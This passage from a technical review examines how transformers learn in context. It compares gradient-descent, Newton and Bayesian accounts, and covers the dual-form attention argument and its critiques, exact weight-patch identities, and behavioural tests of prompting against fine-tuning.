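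They are weaker evidence for Newton's method specifically. The matching number of steps of BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, also grew in proportion to the number of layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, using vectors whose length grows in proportion to $d$. The transformer avoids storing the matrix $M_k$ by keeping the product $M_k x_j$ at each position. Their trained networks also needed little width, since vectors with 32 entries were enough for 20-dimensional problems.

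But the trained network does not follow this construction closely. The construction uses one layer per iteration, while each layer of the trained network seems to make three iterations' worth of progress. The construction also needs five more layers to turn the estimated inverse into a prediction, whereas a linear readout could extract good predictions from the middle of the trained network. The construction uses full attention without a softmax, while the trained network has a softmax and a causal mask.

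Defenders of the gradient-based account can reply that GD++ already uses curvature, because it transforms the inputs with $X^\top X$ at every layer. The methods can be compared by the highest power of $S$ in their solutions, which is about $k$ after $k$ steps of gradient descent and about $2^{k+1}$ after $k$ steps of Newton's method. A GD++ layer replaces $S$ with $(I-\gamma S)\,S\,(I-\gamma S)$, which contains $S^3$, so the highest power can triple with every layer. This explains the fast convergence that Vladymyrov and colleagues proved. Fu and colleagues cite that proof as support for their own position.

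Both sides hold that deep networks correct for curvature. They disagree mainly about whether to call such a method gradient descent, but they also differ in substance about what the middle layers should contain. GD++ changes the answer entries at every layer, while the Newton construction keeps the original entries until the end. The layer-by-layer comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities, but changing the answer entries halfway through the network could.

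### Remembered tasks or ridge regression

In the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, the model infers which hidden concept lies behind the prompt. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible task, and raises the probability of tasks that explain the demonstrations well. It averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by these updated probabilities. The account describes what the model predicts but not how it computes the prediction, so it does not directly compete with the procedure claim. It conflicts with the outcome claim whenever the prior leads to a prediction different from that of ridge regression.

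Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a way to test this. Earlier experiments drew a new weight vector for nearly every training prompt. Raventós and colleagues instead fixed a list of $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ in advance and drew every training task from it. The best possible learner for that list uses the estimate

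$$\hat w = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where the $p_i$ add up to one. This learner chooses among remembered tasks. For new tasks drawn from the full normal distribution, ridge regression is best.

These learners can give quite different estimates. Suppose the list contains only $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has one demonstration, with input 1 and answer 2.5. The two listed weights give errors of 1.5 and 0.5, so the learner that uses the list assigns them probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.98 and estimates $w$ as 2.96. Ridge regression gives $2.5/1.25 = 2$. If the true weight is 2.5, more demonstrations move the ridge estimate towards 2.5, while the other learner's estimate approaches 3, the nearest weight on the list.

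The main experiments used an eight-layer transformer, eight-dimensional inputs and up to 16 demonstrations. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely followed the remembered-task learner. It was nearly optimal on the training tasks but poor at new ones. Ridge regression therefore describes such a network badly, and so does gradient descent on a linear inner model, which has no way to store a list of remembered solutions.

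As the number of training tasks grew, both the network and the remembered-task learner approached ridge regression, but the network did so much faster. In eight dimensions, a list of 32,768 vectors was still far too sparse for the remembered-task learner to come close to ridge regression, yet a network trained on such a list solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues place a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), defined by the effect of training longer on the same list of tasks. Longer training makes the network less like ridge regression on new tasks below the threshold and more like it above, even though the remembered-task learner would score better on the training data. At $2^{15}$ tasks, the network had seen each task in roughly 3,900 prompts, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them.

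A smaller, four-layer network had a lower threshold, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold in the main network, and extra depth or width raised it in the smaller one. The threshold only doubled each time the problem's dimension doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

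The researchers tested whether the network's behavior could be explained by imprecise memory of the training tasks. They compared it with a learner that blurs each remembered vector into a cloud of nearby ones, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better. They conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a normal prior over all weight vectors, so the experiment counts against a prior concentrated on the training tasks, not Bayesian inference in general.

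A single layer can also combine remembered structure with a gradient step. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, analyse one layer of linear attention trained on tasks whose weight vectors all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. The layer learns this subspace during training. When prompts are long and training data plentiful, the main part of its prediction comes from taking one gradient step from zero, which gives the average of $y_i x_i$, and projecting the result onto the subspace. Two noise terms remain, one of which is smaller when the prompt resembles tasks from training. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it closely.

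### Which strategy wins

More recent work asks why training favours one strategy over another. The formula that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their networks' outputs gives the log odds of the memorising strategy after $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorise})}{P(\text{generalise})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta .$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising does on the training data, and $\Delta K^\beta$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The three parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted. Early in training the complexity penalty dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the first term can overtake the penalty, but this happens later when there are more tasks to memorise. Wider MLPs reduced the fitted penalty and led to more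 memorisation.

This contradicts part of what Raventós and colleagues found. The formula implies that a network trained on many tasks should eventually drift back towards memorising, so what they saw as a threshold would be only a very long delay. Wurgaft and colleagues saw such a drift in networks trained to predict coloured balls drawn from urns, but Raventós and colleagues trained their small networks for up to two million steps without seeing the threshold move. The two results may be compatible, because the predicted delay grows without limit as the advantage of memorising shrinks to zero. Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on outputs, so its success does not show how a network carries out either strategy, or whether it contains two separate mechanisms.

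Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internal workings of two-layer transformers that read sequences from Markov chains and predicted the next state. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The sequences came from a fixed list of $K$ chains with ten states each. The networks showed four kinds of behaviour, depending on whether they memorised the chains or generalised to new ones, and whether they used the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs.

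To find the circuit behind each behaviour, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. When a network generalised from pairs, it used an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what came next. When it memorised from pairs, the second attention layer instead averaged information about all the neighbouring pairs into a vector. The last MLP then used this vector and the current state to retrieve the transition probabilities of a known chain.

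They confirmed the averaged vector's causal role by taking it from a sequence produced by one chain and inserting it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then made predictions that followed the first chain. Linear probes also suggested that the vector encodes how likely each known chain is, rather than the pair frequencies. These results are unusually direct evidence that a network infers which remembered task it faces, as the Bayesian account describes.

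Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94 chains, the network learned to memorise before the induction head could form. Slowing the induction head's formation roughly doubled this threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity raised it about tenfold. The lower threshold therefore depends on which circuit develops first. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the network generalised for a while and later memorised, as Wurgaft and colleagues would predict. Above about 7,000, it should generalise indefinitely because it can no longer store the chains. That would support Raventós and colleagues, although the 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how the delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains.

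The two strategies can cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a transformer can solve either from the prompt or from knowledge stored in its weights. In-context learning emerged, but after long training it gave way to a strategy that combines stored knowledge with information from the prompt. The paper attributes the temporary success of in-context learning partly to help from the strategy that eventually replaced it. A description of a network's algorithm may therefore be correct for only one stage of its training.

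### Likelihood-ratio tests

Researchers can also compare a network with a known ideal on classification problems. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which of two normal distributions a query came from, given labelled samples from both. The best decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the query is under each distribution. In one task the distributions had different means, and the ideal rule was linear in the query. In the other they had the same mean but different spreads, and the ideal rule depended on the query's squared length.

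On the task with different spreads, the network was right 83.0% of the time, and an ideal classifier that knew the true distributions was right 84.0% of the time. The network's outputs had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true likelihood ratio. On the task with different means, the network scored 78.3% and the ideal classifier scored 84.6%. This larger gap may not reflect a flaw in the network, because the ideal classifier did not have to estimate the means from a limited sample.

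Chaudhry and Gadkari examined the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's final readout to earlier activations. For the task with different means, the first layer's activations already correlated with the right decision, and several first-layer heads each wrote directly in the direction that determines the output. For the task with different spreads, the logit lens showed almost nothing before the last layer, perhaps because the first layer was computing intermediate quantities such as squared lengths. They also found that the model's outputs correlated only weakly with kernel smoothing of the labels.

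These results suggest that the same architecture can learn different computations for different problems, which is evidence against explaining all in-context learning with a single algorithm. The researchers describe their internal evidence as correlational. It fits a gradient-based procedure about as well as a direct computation of the relevant statistics, and they do not try to decide between them.

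### Why agreement with ridge regression cannot identify a procedure

In standard regression experiments, the Bayesian answer and ridge regression are the same. With normal noise and normally distributed weights, the updated probability of a weight vector $w$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big).$$

This is again a normal distribution, so its average is also its most probable point. That point minimises the squared errors plus $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ times the squared length of $w$, which is the ridge objective. Newton's method, gradient descent and the exact matrix formula all reach this same point. The close agreement between deep transformers and ridge regression therefore supports the outcome claim but does not favour any of these procedures.

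Changing the training distribution can show why the networks agree with ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also drew the true weights from a Laplace distribution, which produces small weights and occasional large ones more often than a normal distribution does. Ridge regression is then no longer the best estimator. Networks trained on enough tasks learned the new optimal estimator, so the agreement with ridge regression in the standard setting reflects the training data more than a built-in preference for fitting by squared error. A supporter of the gradient-based view could propose a different inner loss for these networks, but without independent evidence for that loss, they would only be restating which estimator was optimal.

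Imperfect predictions are more informative about which algorithm a transformer uses, which is why predictions from the middle layers in the experiments by Fu and colleagues could provide evidence against plain gradient descent. Even then, an error curve can only narrow the choice to methods that converge at a similar rate.

Gibson and colleagues built a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit that could not form an induction head, and trained it on a large number of chains. With a wide enough averaged vector, it learned to generalise and approached the same optimal predictions as the induction head. Two networks that had both reached that optimum could not be told apart by their outputs, but their circuits would respond differently to changes in their activations.

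## Comparing a prompt with a change to the model's weights

A pretrained language model that classifies film reviews has no obvious inner model to look for. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the prompt with fine-tuning the language model itself. Their argument starts from an identity that connects attention with training by gradient descent.

### The dual form of attention

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear layer with starting weights $W_0$ on inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. For each input, backpropagation sends the layer an error signal $e_i$, which is minus the learning rate times the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The step on that input adds the outer product $e_i x_i^\top$ to the weights. (An outer product is a matrix whose entries are all the products of an entry of one vector with an entry of the other.) After training, the layer's output for a new input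 $x$ is

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i^\top\Big)x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The last sum is linear attention, with $x$ as the query vector, the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* applies the identity in this direction to see which training examples a trained network uses when it processes a test input.

Dai and colleagues use it in reverse. In a prompt, the query vector $q$ attends both to the demonstrations, with keys $k'_i$ and values $v'_i$, and to the text of the query, with keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$. Without the softmax and its scaling, the attention output is

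$$\sum_j v_j (k_j^\top q) + \sum_i v'_i (k_i'^\top q) = (W_0 + \Delta W)\,q, \qquad W_0 = \sum_j v_j k_j^\top, \quad \Delta W = \sum_i v'_i k_i'^\top .$$

If two demonstrations have the keys $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and the values 2 and 5, then $\Delta W = 2\,(1,0) + 5\,(1,1) = (7,5)$. Applying $\Delta W$ to the query vector $(1,0)$ gives 7, and attention gives the same result, $2\cdot 1 + 5\cdot 1 = 7$. Attending to the demonstrations therefore has the same effect as adding a sum of outer products to a matrix. Dai and colleagues call the values $v'_i$ "meta-gradients" because they take the place of the error signals.

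### When a value is a gradient

The name fits only if the values are prediction errors. In the example, suppose that 2 and 5 are the target answers and that $W_0 = (1,0)$. This $W_0$ predicts 1 for both keys, so the errors are 1 and 4. A gradient step with learning rate 1 on half the summed squared error would add $(1,0) + 4\,(1,1) = (5,4)$ instead of $(7,5)$. Attention would take that step only if its values were 1 and 4, which are the targets minus the predictions of $W_0$.

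A network could learn to compute such values, as the regression constructions do, but the algebra gives no reason to think that GPT models have learned this. The same split works for a network with random weights, and for a prompt that contains unrelated text, such as a recipe, instead of demonstrations.

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, object that Dai and colleagues never specify the loss or the training data. They supply both, and they keep the softmax. They replace keys and query vectors by feature vectors $\phi$ chosen so that $\phi(k)^\top\phi(q) = \exp(k^\top q)$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on the loss

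$$\mathcal{L}(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i^\top\, W\phi(k_i)$$

then adds $\frac1D\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$ to $W$. With $D$ equal to the softmax's normalising sum, this reproduces softmax attention exactly, for any weights and any prompt.

However, this loss is unusual because it doesn't measure an error. It falls whenever the output $W\phi(k_i)$ points further along the value $v_i$, so making $W$ larger can lower it without limit. Its gradient doesn't depend on $W$, so a second step would add the same matrix again. $D$ also changes with the query, so the loss is different for each query. Ren and Liu compare the process with contrastive learning, in which a network learns matching descriptions of two versions of the same item. That may be a better description than fitting answers to inputs.

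The comparison with fine-tuning has another gap, because $W_0$ is not a matrix of trained weights. The layer computes it afresh from the text of the query. Fine-tuning changes the trained matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and in linear attention these act on the query text as

$$(W_V + \Delta W_V)\,XX^\top (W_K + \Delta W_K)^\top q ,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the vectors of that text. Doubling all those vectors doubles $q$ as well and multiplies this expression by eight, whereas it only doubles the demonstrations' contribution $\Delta W q$. So no fixed change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ can stand in for the demonstrations on every query text. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) also concludes that changing a linear attention layer's existing weights cannot replace a prompt, except perhaps in very special cases. Its method makes the conversion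 exact by giving the layer an extra bias term.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on six tasks

Dai and colleagues tested whether prompting and fine-tuning behave alike in practice, which the algebra doesn't settle. They used their two GPT models and six classification datasets, which cover sentiment, subjectivity, news topics and whether one statement follows from another. Each prompt had up to 32 demonstrations. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same demonstrations in the same order, taking one gradient step per demonstration and updating only the key and value matrices. They present the shared examples, order and focus on attention as properties common to in-context learning and fine-tuning, but these similarities result from how they designed the fine-tuning.

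They tuned both methods on validation accuracy, choosing among seven random seeds for the demonstrations and, usually, 36 learning rates for the fine-tuning. Prompting still did much better (accuracy in per cent):

| Model and task | No demonstrations | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights, SST-2 (film reviews) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| 1.3 billion weights, mean of six tasks | 55.4 | 64.2 | 75.5 |
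| 2.7 billion weights, SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.4 | 76.9 | 95.0 |
| 2.7 billion weights, mean of six tasks | 54.4 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

For the smaller model on SST-2, prompting must have been right and fine-tuning wrong on at least 18.8% of the queries. This alone is a serious problem for the claim that prompting does the same thing as this form of fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues instead emphasise how often prompting corrects the same errors as fine-tuning. Of the queries that each model got wrong without demonstrations and right after fine-tuning, the smaller model also got an average of 85.6% right when prompted with demonstrations, and the larger model got 89.4% right.

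This measure leaves out the corrections that only prompting makes, and it is high whenever prompting works well. On SST-2, the smaller model got 29.5% of the queries wrong without demonstrations and 7.3% wrong with them, so prompting corrected at least 75% of the original errors. A fine-tuned model that corrected queries at random would therefore be expected to score at least 75% on this measure, and the actual score was 91.8%. Some of the datasets are also small. The one that tests whether one statement follows from another has only 56 validation examples, and the larger model's perfect score on it is based on only a few corrections.

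The internal comparisons are more relevant to the fine-tuning claim. For each attention layer, Dai and colleagues recorded how the output at the last token changed when they added demonstrations and when they fine-tuned the model. They then measured the cosine between the two changes, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger one, compared with almost 0 for random changes. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so these values are not due to chance, but a cosine of 0.2 still means an angle of about 78 degrees.

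Attention patterns gave similar results. The prompted model's attention within the query text had a cosine similarity of 0.34 with the original model's and 0.44 with the fine-tuned model's (0.36 and 0.43 for the larger model). The attention that prompting and fine-tuning gave to the training tokens had a rank correlation of about 0.2, compared with 0 for random attention weights.

Random vectors are a weak baseline for these comparisons because prompting and fine-tuning both push the same network towards answers such as "positive" and "negative".

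Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new attention layer. They imitated gradient descent with momentum by adding a decaying average of earlier values to the attention output. In a model with 350 million weights, this raised average accuracy on six in-context learning tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count the improvement as support for their account, but the added term could help even if the values aren't gradients, because it gives recent tokens more influence, which they note was already known to help language models.

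### The same measurements on untrained models

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model and found a flaw in the similarity measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before computing the changes, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Let $z$ be the output without demonstrations. Prompting adds a random vector $r$ and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$. Suppose all three are perpendicular, as random vectors in many dimensions nearly are, and that $\|r\|^2 = \|r'\|^2 = 3\|z\|^2$. The two changes have nothing in common, so their cosine is 0. By Pythagoras, the new outputs $z+r$ and $z+r'$ both have length $2\|z\|$. After scaling, the change due to prompting becomes

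$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|} - \frac{z}{\|z\|} = \frac{r-z}{2\|z\|},$$

and the change due to fine-tuning becomes $(r'-z)/2\|z\|$. Both now contain $-z$, because scaling shrinks the part of the output that was there before. Their cosine is

$$\frac{(r-z)^\top(r'-z)}{\|r-z\|\,\|r'-z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{2\|z\|\cdot 2\|z\|} = \frac14 .$$

This is higher than the similarity Dai and colleagues reported for either model. The effect depends on the size of the changes. If $r$ and $r'$ are only as long as $z$, the cosine is about 0.15. On the real model, Deutch and colleagues got an average of 0.187 with the scaling, very close to the original result, and 0.102 without it.

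They then ran the measurements on a model with random weights, and on one that was random except for its trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and normalisation layers. Neither model can learn in context. On the five datasets they used here, the unscaled similarity of attention outputs averaged 0.09 for the trained model, 0.09 for the random one and 0.12 for the partly random one. The original result can therefore be explained without a learned mechanism.

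The results for attention patterns were less one-sided. Deutch and colleagues revised this measure too, so that it compares changes in the patterns rather than the patterns themselves. On the revised measure, the trained model averaged 0.22, the random one 0.15 and the partly random one 0.10, although the trained model did not score highest on every dataset. So training may add some similarity in where the model attends.

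The results from untrained models mainly show that the original scores were not evidence for the fine-tuning claim, though Deutch and colleagues regard them as strong evidence against it. The trained model's score of 0.1 is more direct evidence against the claim, because if two procedures changed the network in the same way, the cosine similarity between their changes should be near 1.

### Information from later layers

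Layer causality is a reason to expect a poor match. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $a$ in the first layer and by $b$ in the second. The input is 1, the target is 2 and $a = 1$. If $b = 1$, the output is 1, and gradient descent raises $a$ to bring the output closer to 2. If $b = -1$, the output is −1, and gradient descent lowers $a$ instead. The first layer has the same input and target in both cases, but the right change to $a$ depends on $b$, which is in a later layer. Backpropagation carries information about $b$ back to the first layer, which a forward pass cannot do.

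This does not prove that implicit gradient descent is impossible. The weights of later layers are fixed after pretraining, so earlier layers could have learned something about how later ones respond. Deutch and colleagues mention a construction in which a transformer trains a smaller transformer, including the backward pass, within its own forward pass, but they know of no sign that real models do this.

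To find out how much layer causality matters, they designed a variant of fine-tuning that respects it. They apply the model's final readout to the output of each attention layer, as if the network ended there, and measure the loss on the next token. Each layer then takes a gradient step on its own loss, and no gradient passes to any other layer. Averaged over all six datasets, the similarity to in-context learning was as follows:

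| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Layer-by-layer variant |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output, scaled | 0.187 | 0.279 |
| Change in attention output, unscaled | 0.102 | 0.167 |
| Attention pattern (original measure) | 0.435 | 0.283 |
| Change in attention pattern | 0.267 | 0.336 |

The variant did better on both corrected measures, except on the news-topic dataset. It did worse on the original measure of attention patterns, which penalises any method that moves the model far from its starting point. The variant had much larger gradients, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that these, rather than layer causality, explained its higher scores. The changes it makes have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with those made by ordinary fine-tuning, so it is not a rough version of that method either.

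Scores of 0.17 and 0.34 are still low. But Deutch and colleagues caution that their measures assume a match in every layer, and that a looser correspondence may hold, for example if only some layers do something like gradient descent. They used one model, and four of their six datasets concern sentiment or subjectivity. Their results are strong evidence against the claim as Dai and colleagues tested it, but much weaker evidence against a version limited to a few layers. Nobody has stated that version precisely enough to test in this way.

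### An exact identity for the MLP

In *Learning without training* (2025, revised 2026), Dherin, Munn and colleagues look for the weight change in the MLP instead of the attention layer. This allows an exact result without removing the softmax.

Let $a$ be the attention output at the query when the model sees the query alone, and $a_C$ the output when it also sees the context $C$. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. If a matrix $M$ satisfies

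$$(W+M)\,a = W a_C ,$$

then the MLP with weights $W+M$ and no context computes exactly what the original MLP computes with the context, whatever comes after this first step. The condition is the same as $Ma = W(a_C - a)$. One solution is

$$M = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2},$$

since $a^\top a/\|a\|^2 = 1$. It exists whenever $a$ is not zero. As a single outer product, it has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of one vector. Dherin and colleagues prove that it has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the solutions, and that it leaves $W$ unchanged for any input perpendicular to $a$.

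For a two-dimensional example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C = \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The context shifts the attention output by $(1,-1)$, which $W$ turns into $(0,-2)$. The formula gives

$$M = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}0\\-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W+M = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

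The changed matrix maps $a = (1,1)$ to $(2,0)$, which is also what the original matrix returns for $a_C$.

A real transformer block also adds the attention output directly to the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. The difference $a_C - a$ is missing from the residual stream too, so Dherin and colleagues add it to the MLP's final bias (a constant vector added to the layer's output). With such a patch in every block, the network gives the same output without the context as the original network gives with it. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the two outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

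### Other architectures and positions

Many current language models have no such bias. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the identity to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models, where two matrices read the MLP's input and a final normalisation step rescales its output. Each of these matrices gets a rank-one patch of the same form as $M$. Since there is no bias to absorb the difference $a_C - a$, the normalisation step's trained scale factors $m$ change instead. Each changes by the corresponding entry of $a_C - a$ divided by the same entry of the MLP's normalised output.

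The division causes numerical problems when an entry is close to zero. Goldwaser and colleagues had Gemma 3 write a weather forecast for Mars, and recomputed the patches for every new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model without the prompt chose the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. With 16-bit numbers, which are less precise, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens. A variant that puts most of the change into another matrix restored full agreement. The method also worked for a prompt containing an image and for the model Falcon. It can fail when a block ends in a normalisation without trainable scale factors, because the MLP's output then has a maximum length, and the difference it must absorb can exceed that.

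*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to any block and any position in the prompt, each with its own patch. In the paper's theorem, the patched block receives only the query's vector but returns the output that the original block gives for some other token. A rank-one matrix can send any nonzero vector to any other vector, so a rank-one patch can make the query look like a different token.

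### What an identity true of any weights can explain

Dherin and colleagues also describe the patches as a form of gradient descent. As the context grows one token at a time, the patched matrix moves through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, and they write each move as a gradient step on a loss that changes with every token. But any sequence can be written this way. For example, if a number goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4, the moves are gradient steps with learning rate 1 on the losses $-2w$ and $3w$. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the content of their result is in the size and direction of the steps, which measure how much each token changes the attention output. Their loss, like Ren and Liu's, is linear in the weights and has no minimum.

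They offer two reasons to think that the dynamics are more than algebra. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the patch amounts to one gradient step on a least-squares loss, which repeats the existence result from the regression constructions. They also fine-tuned the MLP of a one-layer transformer on two-dimensional regression examples and compared the results with the patches for the same examples. Fine-tuning and the patches reduced test error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. This is the right kind of comparison for the fine-tuning claim, because gradient training could have produced a very different matrix. However, the transformer was trained on regression, and the corresponding measurements by Deutch and colleagues on a language model were low.

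The identity holds even for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no task. It also holds if a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one after another, replaces attention. When Dherin and colleagues tried this, the patches kept changing erratically as the context grew, whereas with attention the changes shrank towards zero. They suggest that this is why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. If so, the difference comes from what attention computes, since the identity holds for both designs.

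The formula for $M$ also contains $a_C$, which the model obtains only by attending to the demonstrations, so whatever it learns from them is already in $a_C$ before the patch can be calculated. Dherin and colleagues state that no transformer actually carries out the weight change, and Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence does not imply that the model runs this learning algorithm. Goldwaser and colleagues also note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that patching only the last few layers works almost as well as patching all of them. The patches therefore cannot show where in the network the learning takes place.

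The clearest difference from fine-tuning is that $M$ depends on the query. Suppose the same context shifts the attention output for another query by the same amount, $(1,-1)$, but the output without context is now $(1,0)$. The patch should again contribute $(0,-2)$, but the matrix $M$ from the example contributes only $(0,-1)$. Fine-tuning produces the same weights for all queries, so having an exact patch for each query separately is a much weaker property than having one patch that works for all of them.

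Whether a single patch can serve many queries is an empirical question, and the answer could have been no. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, computed one for Gemma 3 with a billion weights. For each layer, they ran the model on a set of examples with and without the prompt, added the average difference in attention output as a fixed vector, and fitted a fixed matrix to the individual patches by least squares. They compared the accuracy of the patched model without the prompt with that of the original model with it (in per cent):

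| Task | Prompt, original weights | No prompt, patched weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Country to capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| 32 made-up word pairs | 100 | 91 |

The effect of the prompt is close to that of a fixed change to the weights for arithmetic and translation, but not for capitals, at least with this method. On the made-up pairs, accuracy also fell considerably when the questions were worded differently from the examples used to make the patch, so the patch had partly encoded the wording of those examples.

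These results support the claim that a prompt can act like a change to the weights, but not the further claim that the change resembles the one fine-tuning would make. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted their patches to the activations of the prompted model, without computing the gradient of any loss on the demonstrations' answers. Even a patch that reproduced the prompt's effect perfectly might differ from the change that gradient training on the same demonstrations would produce.

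## Behavioural tests on pretrained language models

Researchers can also test a pretrained language model on ordinary text by examining only its answers, not its activations. These tests are most directly relevant to the outcome claim and the fine-tuning claim.

### The order of the demonstrations

One of Shen and colleagues' arguments against the gradient-descent account concerns the order of the demonstrations. Gradient descent on the average loss does not depend on the order of the examples, so in-context learning can be equivalent to it only if reordering the demonstrations leaves the model's answers unchanged.

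They tested this on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, using AGNews, a dataset of news stories sorted by topic. They prompted the model with the same eight demonstrations in ten orders and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations in each order, separately using gradient descent on all the examples together, stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights after each small batch) and Adam. Prompting was much more sensitive to order than any of the three fine-tuning methods. They found the same with GPT-J and Qwen-7B.

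This is good evidence against full-batch gradient descent. It also counts against the exact form of the outcome claim, since least squares and ridge regression don't depend on the order of the examples either.

It does not rule out online gradient descent, which uses the demonstrations one at a time. Ding and colleagues showed that the regression construction becomes this method under a causal mask. In the running example, where the answer is 2 for $(1,0)$ and 5 for $(1,1)$, one pass of their version predicts 3.5 for $(1,0)$ with the demonstrations in one order and 2 with them in the other.

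Shen and colleagues included stochastic gradient descent and Adam to cover methods of this kind, but they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes and measured order sensitivity every 20. Repeated passes shrink the effect of order. In the running example, each further pass halves the gap between the two predictions, so it falls from 1.5 to about three millionths after 20 passes. Shen and colleagues also found that sensitivity fell as fine-tuning went on. A single pass would have been a fairer comparison, because a language model reads its prompt once.

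### Prompted and fine-tuned answers

Shen and colleagues also compared the answers of prompted and fine-tuned models on four datasets: AGNews, the film reviews of SST-2, and RTE and CB, which ask whether one statement follows from another. They either prompted LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations or fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations with a range of learning rates. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two models shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

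The baseline was the agreement between two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. A prompted model and a fine-tuned model agreed clearly less than that. On AGNews, the gap was about as large in models with 1.5 billion weights as in LLaMA-7B.

Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, using different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs had little overlap except early in training. Low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning therefore cannot show that the two differ in kind, though it is evidence against equivalence with any of the settings they tried. With a single demonstration, some version of fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of prompting on every dataset, but the version differed from one dataset to the next.

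Prompting usually did better, and its accuracy rose faster with more demonstrations. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned on 512 examples to see whether a shortage of data explained the difference (accuracy in per cent):

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on 8 examples | Fine-tuned on 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 42 | 69 |
| CB | 39 | 72 |
| SST-2 | 49 | 75 |
| RTE | 36 | 65 |

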